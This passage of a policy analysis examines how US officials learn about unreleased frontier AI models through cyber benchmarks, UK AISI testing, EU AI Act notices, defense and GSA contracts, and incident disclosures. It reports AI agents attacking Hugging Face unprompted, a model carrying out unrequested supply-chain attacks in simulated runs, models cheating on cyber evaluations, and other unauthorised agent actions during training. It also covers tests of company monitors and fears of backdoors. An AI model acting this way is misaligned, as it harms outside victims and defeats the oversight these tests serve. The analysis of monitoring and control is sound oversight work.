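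Liu proposes a compromise that would keep the benchmark secret. The Department of War would appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

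Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu models her proposal on FedRAMP, the program through which agencies approve cloud services after outside assessors examine them. She also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A water utility could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal.

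The proposal would probably improve the assessments, because a second technical team can find faults in a test that its designers missed. However, the assessors would be less independent than they look. They work under contract to the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. Adding a team would also use some of the 30 days, though Liu considers this manageable because the centers already have staff and contracts in place. Published partner criteria would be easier to introduce and would address the fear of favoritism more directly.

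Neither reform would tell officials about more training runs. Outside assessors would see only the models that developers had chosen to submit.

### What the assessment leaves out

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would stay below the threshold. The leaked description of the framework refers to national security in general, which may give officials some room to consider other risks, but the order ties the designation to cyber skills. Other arrangements cover biological and chemical weapons less formally. CAISI and its partner agencies can test for them under CAISI's agreements, and the White House Accord of September mentions both. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies that signed it promised to use internal controls to monitor their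 own models for such threats during training and deployment.

Loss of control is also outside the assessment. A cyber benchmark tests whether a model can break into a system when asked to, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being asked. The benchmark score is a poor guide to this danger, because a skilled model may be obedient and a less skilled one may cause trouble in a badly secured test environment. The NSA has dealt with the danger separately, in voluntary practices issued with NIST and CISA in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that these advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. The practices also cover preparation for such incidents.

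Section 3 has no compute threshold and does not depend on where a run takes place. A developer could carry out a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the reporting threshold of the 2023 order, without any contact with the NSA if it thought the model would be weak at hacking. A much smaller run aimed at cyber tasks could produce a covered model. Capability is arguably a better measure of danger than compute, but someone has to know about a model before they can measure its capability, and the old threshold did not require anyone to predict that capability. The 2026 order's security conditions protect a company's model and secrets while the government has access, but they don't require the company to explain how it guards its own copies.

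If open models are excluded, as reported, officials also get no early look at the releases that are hardest to undo. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Internal use is the largest omission for anyone interested in training. Suppose a company lets its engineers use a checkpoint from 1 April, finishes training on 1 June and plans to give the model to partners on 1 September. A full 30-day window opens on 2 August, four months after internal use began. By then the model may have written much of the code for its successor. The reported restriction on employees would interrupt this work during the review but not before. If the company keeps the model for its own use, the window never opens, because it is counted back from a planned release.

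## What Washington learns from the UK institute and other foreign bodies

Much of the best public evidence about unreleased American models now comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the British government's science and technology department. It tests many of the same models as CAISI and still publishes results on them. UK AISI says its work includes informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments. US officials can read its public reports and may learn more in private.

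### Agreements between London and Washington

No known arrangement obliges either government to share test results. The oldest is a memorandum of understanding signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the two institutes "intend to" do: develop a shared approach to evaluation, test at least one publicly accessible model together, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all their activities.

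Under the memorandum, information sharing must comply with national laws and contracts. A developer that lends UK AISI an unreleased model can therefore use confidentiality terms in their agreement to limit what the UK may tell the US government. UK AISI's short description of the memorandum also mentions sharing access to models. The British minister who signed the memorandum gave Parliament a narrower list that leaves this out, in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), so the narrower version is probably closer to what the governments agreed.

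The Trump administration made its own agreement with Britain, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* for the deal, the institutes are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The clause on the institutes does not mention sharing information, but the deal leaves existing agreements unchanged. The deal creates no legally binding obligations, and either side can leave by giving notice.

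Three months later the United States suspended the deal over trade. Kratsios wanted "substantial progress" in talks unrelated to AI, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Officials tentatively restarted work in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy (CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The institutes still tested Kimi K3 together that July. Their cooperation seems to depend more on working relationships between technical staff than on the deal, which is encouraging as long as those staff stay.

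An international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped launch in November 2024, gives Washington another forum. Members compare methods and run joint exercises, but they don't have to share their findings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Most of them can probably tell Washington little about unreleased American models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

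Intelligence channels may matter more than any of this. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share sensitive reporting on AI security through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to a statement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of those two countries, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which works with UK AISI on some of its tests, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Britain therefore has an easy way to send a worrying result to the agency that decides which models are covered frontier models, though it is not publicly known whether it does so.

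### The joint tests of 2024

Jackson reports that Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. The US institute did not sign its first agreements with developers until two months later. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the one on Claude also covered safeguards. The institutes then published joint reports.

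The American institute tested the models on 40 public hacking challenges and allowed ten attempts at each. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best older model. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent, four challenges more than the best older model. UK AISI used a different set of 47 challenges. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 percent and the best older model solved 46 percent.

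o1 did better than its predecessors on the American test but worse on the British one. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, since they used different puzzles and a few puzzles could change the ranking. But either government, testing alone, would have been more confident in its ranking than the evidence justified. This is a good reason for two governments to test the same model, especially when the results decide who gets the model and when.

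### British tests of American models in 2026

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. One test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested soon afterwards, did so in two of ten. The difference is far too small to rank the models, but officials learned that two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other.

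In late September, UK AISI reported tests of what a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would do without being asked, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

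These rates don't predict how often the public version would attack anyone, because that version has filters. They are more relevant to the company's own tests, where staff may remove the filters. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Washington has no comparable public measure of what a model does unprompted.

The most recent British results, from 1 December, came from a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defenses. UK AISI had not planted a route through the network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours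 and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The press also reported a much faster time for GPT-6.2 Astra of 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, presumably for a single run. UK AISI had spent five months preparing the range, and its director, Henry de Zoete, had expected the tests to stay useful for much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

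UK AISI attached many caveats to the result. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and some standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation. Unlike most real networks, the simulated one was small and had no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

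Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be, since a real attacker could have a human expert steer the models or could spend more. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The comparison between models is the most reliable part of the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the range that both Astra models always solved, and an unrealistic network can't easily explain that difference.

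A tester with a smaller budget might have missed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if almost all of these were repeated input, the run would count as about 1.5 million of CAISI's weighted tokens, 50% more than its limit for a hacking puzzle. CAISI could set a higher limit for a large network, but that would need funding. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

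The same month, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, so testers have to read records of the runs as well as the scores. An official in Washington who receives only the scores from London can't check for cheating.

Publication also comes late. OpenAI confirmed that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results came out two weeks after the model went on sale. Britain's prime minister saw them before publication. If the NSA or CAISI did too, they had a chance to act earlier. But an American agency that relies on the published report learns about the danger after customers have the model.

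### How far Washington can rely on London

UK AISI can do several things that CAISI cannot or currently does not:

- publish its findings on American models, which officials have told CAISI to stop doing;
- spend months building a private test, on a budget about eight times CAISI's;
- show publicly that it finds flaws in unreleased models, with dozens of vulnerabilities to its credit according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri;
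- report on companies' internal monitors, after trying to defeat them;
- report to a government that has no power to dismiss a developer's American critics or reward its friends in Washington.

The work on internal monitors, which UK AISI described in July, is unusual because it concerns safeguards inside the companies. Such monitors can detect a model misbehaving while it works for the company's own staff. Officials who test them can find out whether a developer would notice this behavior, which is hard to learn from a checkpoint alone. The tests still don't show how much work the company gives its models or what the monitors have already caught.

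American officials can also check their findings against British ones. UK AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. Agreement between the two institutes is stronger evidence than either result alone. They could still share some errors, because they share some methods and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

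But UK AISI, like CAISI, cannot demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to compel access and that giving it this power would require legislation. It mostly sees late checkpoints from companies that choose to cooperate, so its tests miss the same things as CAISI's. It also has no register of training runs to share with Washington. An American nuclear laboratory can also judge some answers about weapons that British testers may not be cleared to assess.

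British secrecy makes the gaps harder to see. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the UK government publishes nothing about a model, a member of Congress can't tell whether the tests went well, are still under way or never happened.

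Washington could reasonably save resources by using British tests to supplement its own. But British tests are a poor substitute for American ones, because a foreign institute chooses its tests for its own government and its access depends partly on the White House.

### The request to test American models first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported for Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

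A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and claimed that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That may be true, but it had not previously prevented the British from getting early access. De Zoete had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both accounts can be true if American agencies saw Astra first and the British followed before the launch.

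The request also fits one reading of Executive Order 14409. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview of covered models before any other trusted partner. But the order makes that preview voluntary, and a White House request that a close ally get access last goes beyond offering companies an early review.

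Anthropic appeared to comply with the request. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it announced as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. De Zoete had already acknowledged in the letter that the model was missing, so Anthropic was withholding it before the request became public. Bloomberg reported that the company gave UK AISI no explanation. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. There is no public evidence that OpenAI held back a model because of the request.

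The British government played down the effect and said it was working closely with Washington, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models.

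Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, UK AISI's test of it is good evidence that access did resume, at least for OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1. Conner had asked whether the administration's framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal settles that question for Britain, at least for now, but not for Canada or Japan.

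The administration had a defensible reason for wanting to go first. If a model can find flaws in federal networks, agencies benefit from knowing about them before other organizations have access, and every extra copy or account is another thing to secure. A delay of a few days for the British would do little harm, but a long one would hurt Washington too, because British findings are most useful to American officials before a launch, when a disagreement like the one over o1 could still change their decision. Testing in parallel would preserve that benefit. To address security concerns, UK AISI could use the model through an API while the weights stay with the company.

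### Earlier notice in Brussels

The European Union, unlike the UK or the US federal government, has a law requiring notice of large training runs. Its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold in Executive Order 14110. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it "becomes known" that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025 and covers American companies that put their models on the European market, wherever they train them.

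The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so its run would pass 10²⁵ on the third day. Even if the notice period started only then, the company's notice would be due by about day 17 of a 90-day run. It should usually be due sooner, because a company would work out roughly how much computing it will do before reserving that many chips for three months. The Act's preamble makes the same point about planning. For a run arranged at short notice, the European deadline works better than the quarterly filings BIS proposed in 2024.

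On paper, the European Commission is entitled to earlier notice of many American runs than the US government is, but it is less certain how early the notices actually arrive. The Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a company might argue that it need not give notice until it has decided to sell the model in Europe. The Act's phrase about a threshold that *will* be met suggests otherwise, because it would have little purpose if companies had to report only finished models. A company may never have to report a model that it doesn't sell in Europe and keeps for its own engineers.

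The notice also only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it need not include the location of the cluster or the results of tests on each checkpoint. Other parts of the Act require providers of these models to evaluate them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act also allows the Commission to request documents and carry out its own evaluations. The Commission could therefore follow up a notice with questions that an American agency can currently ask only as a favor. Washington may still hear first in some cases, as it did when OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay, but only if the company chooses to tell it.

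The Commission can't freely forward a notice to Washington, because Article 78 of the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It may exchange such information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing adequate protection. No such arrangement with the United States for these notices appears to be public. CAISI might not qualify as a regulator, since it cannot issue regulations, so BIS would be a better candidate.

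An information-sharing arrangement with the European Commission is politically unlikely for now. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and CAISI's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign rules. The administration would have to ask for information gathered under the kind of law it opposes, and the Commission would have to trust the administration with European regulatory files.

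American officials could more simply ask the companies for copies of what they send the Commission. The confidentiality rules bind the Commission and other authorities, and they don't stop a developer from sharing its own submissions with its government. A company that has already calculated the compute and written the notice could send a copy with almost no extra work. Congress could also require companies to share copies, although a law that covered only models bound for the European market would miss models that a company doesn't release.

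## Defense and civilian contracts as a source of information

The federal government also buys frontier models. As a customer, it can ask for information that a regulator would need a law to obtain, and it can refuse to buy until it gets an answer. Federal buyers have learned a good deal this way about how finished models behave, but very little about how they were trained. These contracts can also end suddenly, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed.

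### What a buyer can learn

A contract can give an agency the right to receive reports by a certain date, require the vendor to pass a security review, and test the product before accepting it. The agency can enforce these rights even after everyone involved has left. Its staff also learn informally by working with the vendor. They notice which requests the model refuses, and an engineer who comes to fix the problem may mention what the next model will do better, though the agency has no right to be told this.

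Anthropic's work for the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it became the subject of a court case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the work based largely on statements by Anthropic's staff, most of which the government did not dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work.

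The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP. Officials learn something about a company's security from such reviews. But the reviews focus mainly on the people and systems that will handle government information, and the company may train its models on different machines.

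The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise the tests. Once installed, the model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or read the Pentagon's prompts. Pentagon testers can therefore repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, which CAISI cannot be sure of doing through a company's API. But the testers only test for their intended uses, and a model that passes tests for intelligence analysis might still help someone make a pathogen.

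Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon therefore learns from each delivery that Anthropic has finished another model, but not how large the training run was or where it took place.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A test designed for other users could easily have missed the problem.

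### The Pentagon's agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In July it made agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to the same amount. Anthropic's agreement covered two years of work on integrating AI across the Defense Department. A court's description of that agreement mentions no duty to report training runs.

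OpenAI announced another deal to supply the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence of what the deal contained, because he was writing about a rival hours after Anthropic lost the government as a customer.

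An office that buys a model for classified work learns things about it that the developer doesn't know. Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If the model behaves strangely during classified work, the Pentagon may be the only organization that knows, and it may be unable to tell a civilian agency whose staff lack clearances.

The contract term that the Pentagon has pushed hardest is the "any lawful use" provision. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include it. The provision governs what the Pentagon may do with a model, but gives it no right to learn how the company trained the model.

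In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as tampering and model theft, and to put them into contracts. Vendors might then have to explain how they protect their weights, as Executive Order 14110 once required, but only for models the Pentagon buys.

### Rules for civilian purchases

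In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. GSA reached similar agreements with OpenAI and Google that month, all at nominal prices.

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guide federal agencies' purchases of AI. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, directs agencies to prevent vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. It mainly protects the government's information and does little to help agencies obtain information from vendors.

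The second, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an order by President Trump against ideological bias in models. It tells agencies to ask vendors of language models for an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to send feedback, and a model, system or data card, which is a document summarizing how a developer trained and tested a model. Leading developers already publish such documents, usually when they release a model. Agencies may also ask about pre-training and post-training steps that affect a model's accuracy or neutrality, which is the closest that general purchasing policy comes to asking about training.

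GSA then drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) reports that the first draft would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used in the work. Contractors would also have had to disclose "model training methods and system limitations", according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), and let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose.

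Industry objected that the draft was too broad. A second draft in June dropped the broad license and added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule on Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes how the scope narrowed. The clause is technically a deviation from GSA's existing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

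| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Any contract in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which the language model is a "material feature" and directly receives or produces government data |
| Training methods | Vendor must disclose | Trade-secret exception to documentation requirements | No disclosure requirement reported |
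| Foreign links | Ban on foreign AI components | Ban removed | Vendor must disclose changes made for foreign governments |

The final clause still gives the government some useful information. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test models and suspend their use. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system must offer "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that works through intermediate steps must give the agency a summary of the steps it records, but it need not explain the model's internal reasoning. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovery and provide daily updates afterwards.

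Because the clause is limited to government data, it would not require a report if a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model from a cluster that held no such data. It also would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

The contractor may not know the answers anyway, because many agencies buy AI from a company that builds a service on someone else's model. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor may depend on the model's developer for news of changes, incidents and foreign modifications. Suppose a developer trains a new model from March to May, uses it internally over the summer and supplies it to the contractor in September. Even if the developer and contractor both give prompt notice, the agency might not hear about the model until three months after its training ended.

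### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the model's use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. The court describes their disagreement as being about how Claude could be used and does not mention access to training information.

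The emails gave the Pentagon some of the information a careful buyer should want. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

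Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

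Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a supply chain risk is the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) uses the words "any person" instead of "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this difference allowed the courts to reach opposite results.

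The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Michael's four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth's announcement, was the government's only analysis of the risk. In it, Michael warned that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Anthropic could not access installed models, and argued instead that the company might poison a future one.

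That argument shows the limits of buying models as a way to learn about their training. After two years of use, an 18-month vetting and tests of every model, the Pentagon still told a court that it could not trust what Anthropic might do while training the next one. The judge correctly noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss tampering during training. The worry still has some basis, because a good backdoor is designed to stay hidden during tests. A right to inspect training data and records would be one way to address it. The papers supporting the designation don't discuss this or any other less drastic measure, although § 3252 required Hegseth to consider such measures.

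The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

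Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope of Department of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC. The majority did not see the exclusion as punishment for speech and attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

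On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

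The case entered December without a known decision on rehearing. Anthropic had a permanent injunction against the § 3252 designation, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic's products under FASCSA. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had earlier asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Officials can learn from such certifications where a model is in use, but not how the company made it.

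### Access during the dispute

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. GSA removed it from USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The court's account does not make clear whether the paused work included safety testing.

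Parts of the Commerce Department also removed Anthropic's products in early March. But CAISI, which belongs to the same department, kept its access and had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company by 5 May.

Anthropic also kept talking to officials. It briefed senior people at several agencies before giving Mythos Preview to anyone outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the end of February. By mid-April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, both NASA and the NSA were deploying Mythos. The injunction of 26 March made this easier but did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products.

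The government lost less knowledge from the break than Trump's order suggested it would. The most likely loss was at the Pentagon, which tests Claude models before installing them and has no need to while it is removing Claude. Other agencies lost some of the informal knowledge that comes from using Claude daily, at least for a few weeks.

The government cannot count on the same result next time. Anthropic had a model that could find flaws in the government's own systems, so officials had a strong reason to keep talking to the company. Anthropic was also trying to persuade a court that it was a reliable partner. A company with a less useful model might have left.

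### Purchasing power in place of regulation

There is a reasonable case for using contracts instead of a reporting law. Agencies can act without waiting for Congress, as GSA did when it adopted its clause ahead of formal rulemaking. They can ask detailed questions about a particular model, and a vendor that lies risks losing the contract. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision undervalues what the military must be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI. He is concerned with control over how the military uses the technology, but a buyer with that much bargaining power could also demand information about training.

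Contracts generally cover only the product the government buys. If a developer trains five large models and sells one to an agency, the agency has no obvious right to ask about the other four, which may include the most dangerous. GSA could require companies to disclose all large training runs as a condition of selling to the government. This would work with companies that want the business, but they would fight it, since they objected even to the much narrower March draft.

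Developers can also decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that losing all its federal and defense-contractor business could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". If that means at least $2 billion, the agreement accounts for 5 percent or less of the loss. Most of the pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers, but the government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military suppliers from doing any business with the company.

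Even when an agency learns something important through a contract, it may not share it with the rest of the government. The office that manages the contract has no particular reason to tell CAISI, and confidentiality terms or classification may prevent it from doing so. This limit is the easiest to fix, because GSA already has an agreement with CAISI on evaluating AI systems, and a contract could let agencies share test results and incident reports with government evaluators. The vendor would have to agree, but it would not have to give the government any additional information.

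The effect on vendors' candor is harder to fix. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. They may have had none or decided that raising them would be bad for business, and the Pentagon can't tell which. The CDC episode gives vendors more reason to keep quiet, because a problem that Anthropic had helped to solve apparently became evidence against it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A firm that fears such punishment will think carefully before describing a model's failures to the same officials.

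Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that Anthropic lost its business for refusing a contract term, not for reporting a flaw, and the D.C. Circuit saw it the same way. Anthropic also kept briefing the government about Mythos. Both points are fair, but Anthropic was already well known for raising such concerns, so its behavior is poor evidence of how a more cautious supplier would act.

The survival of CAISI's agreement suggests that keeping testers separate from buyers would help. The Pentagon did the opposite with Anthropic. Michael negotiated the contract and also wrote the risk assessment against the company, although under Pentagon rules that was the intelligence chief's job. He now has a senior role in the Super Intelligence Force, so a company deciding how much to tell the Force will know that one of the Force's leaders is also a customer.

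## Incident disclosures and company commitments

In 2026, officials got some of their most detailed information about unreleased models from accidents. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, written by a security company executive, says the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the developer.

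Five cases have enough public dates to show roughly when a government found out:

| Event (2026) | Happened | Developer noticed | A government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; date of OpenAI's notice not public | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models reach three outside organizations | From April | During a summer review | Not public | 30 July |
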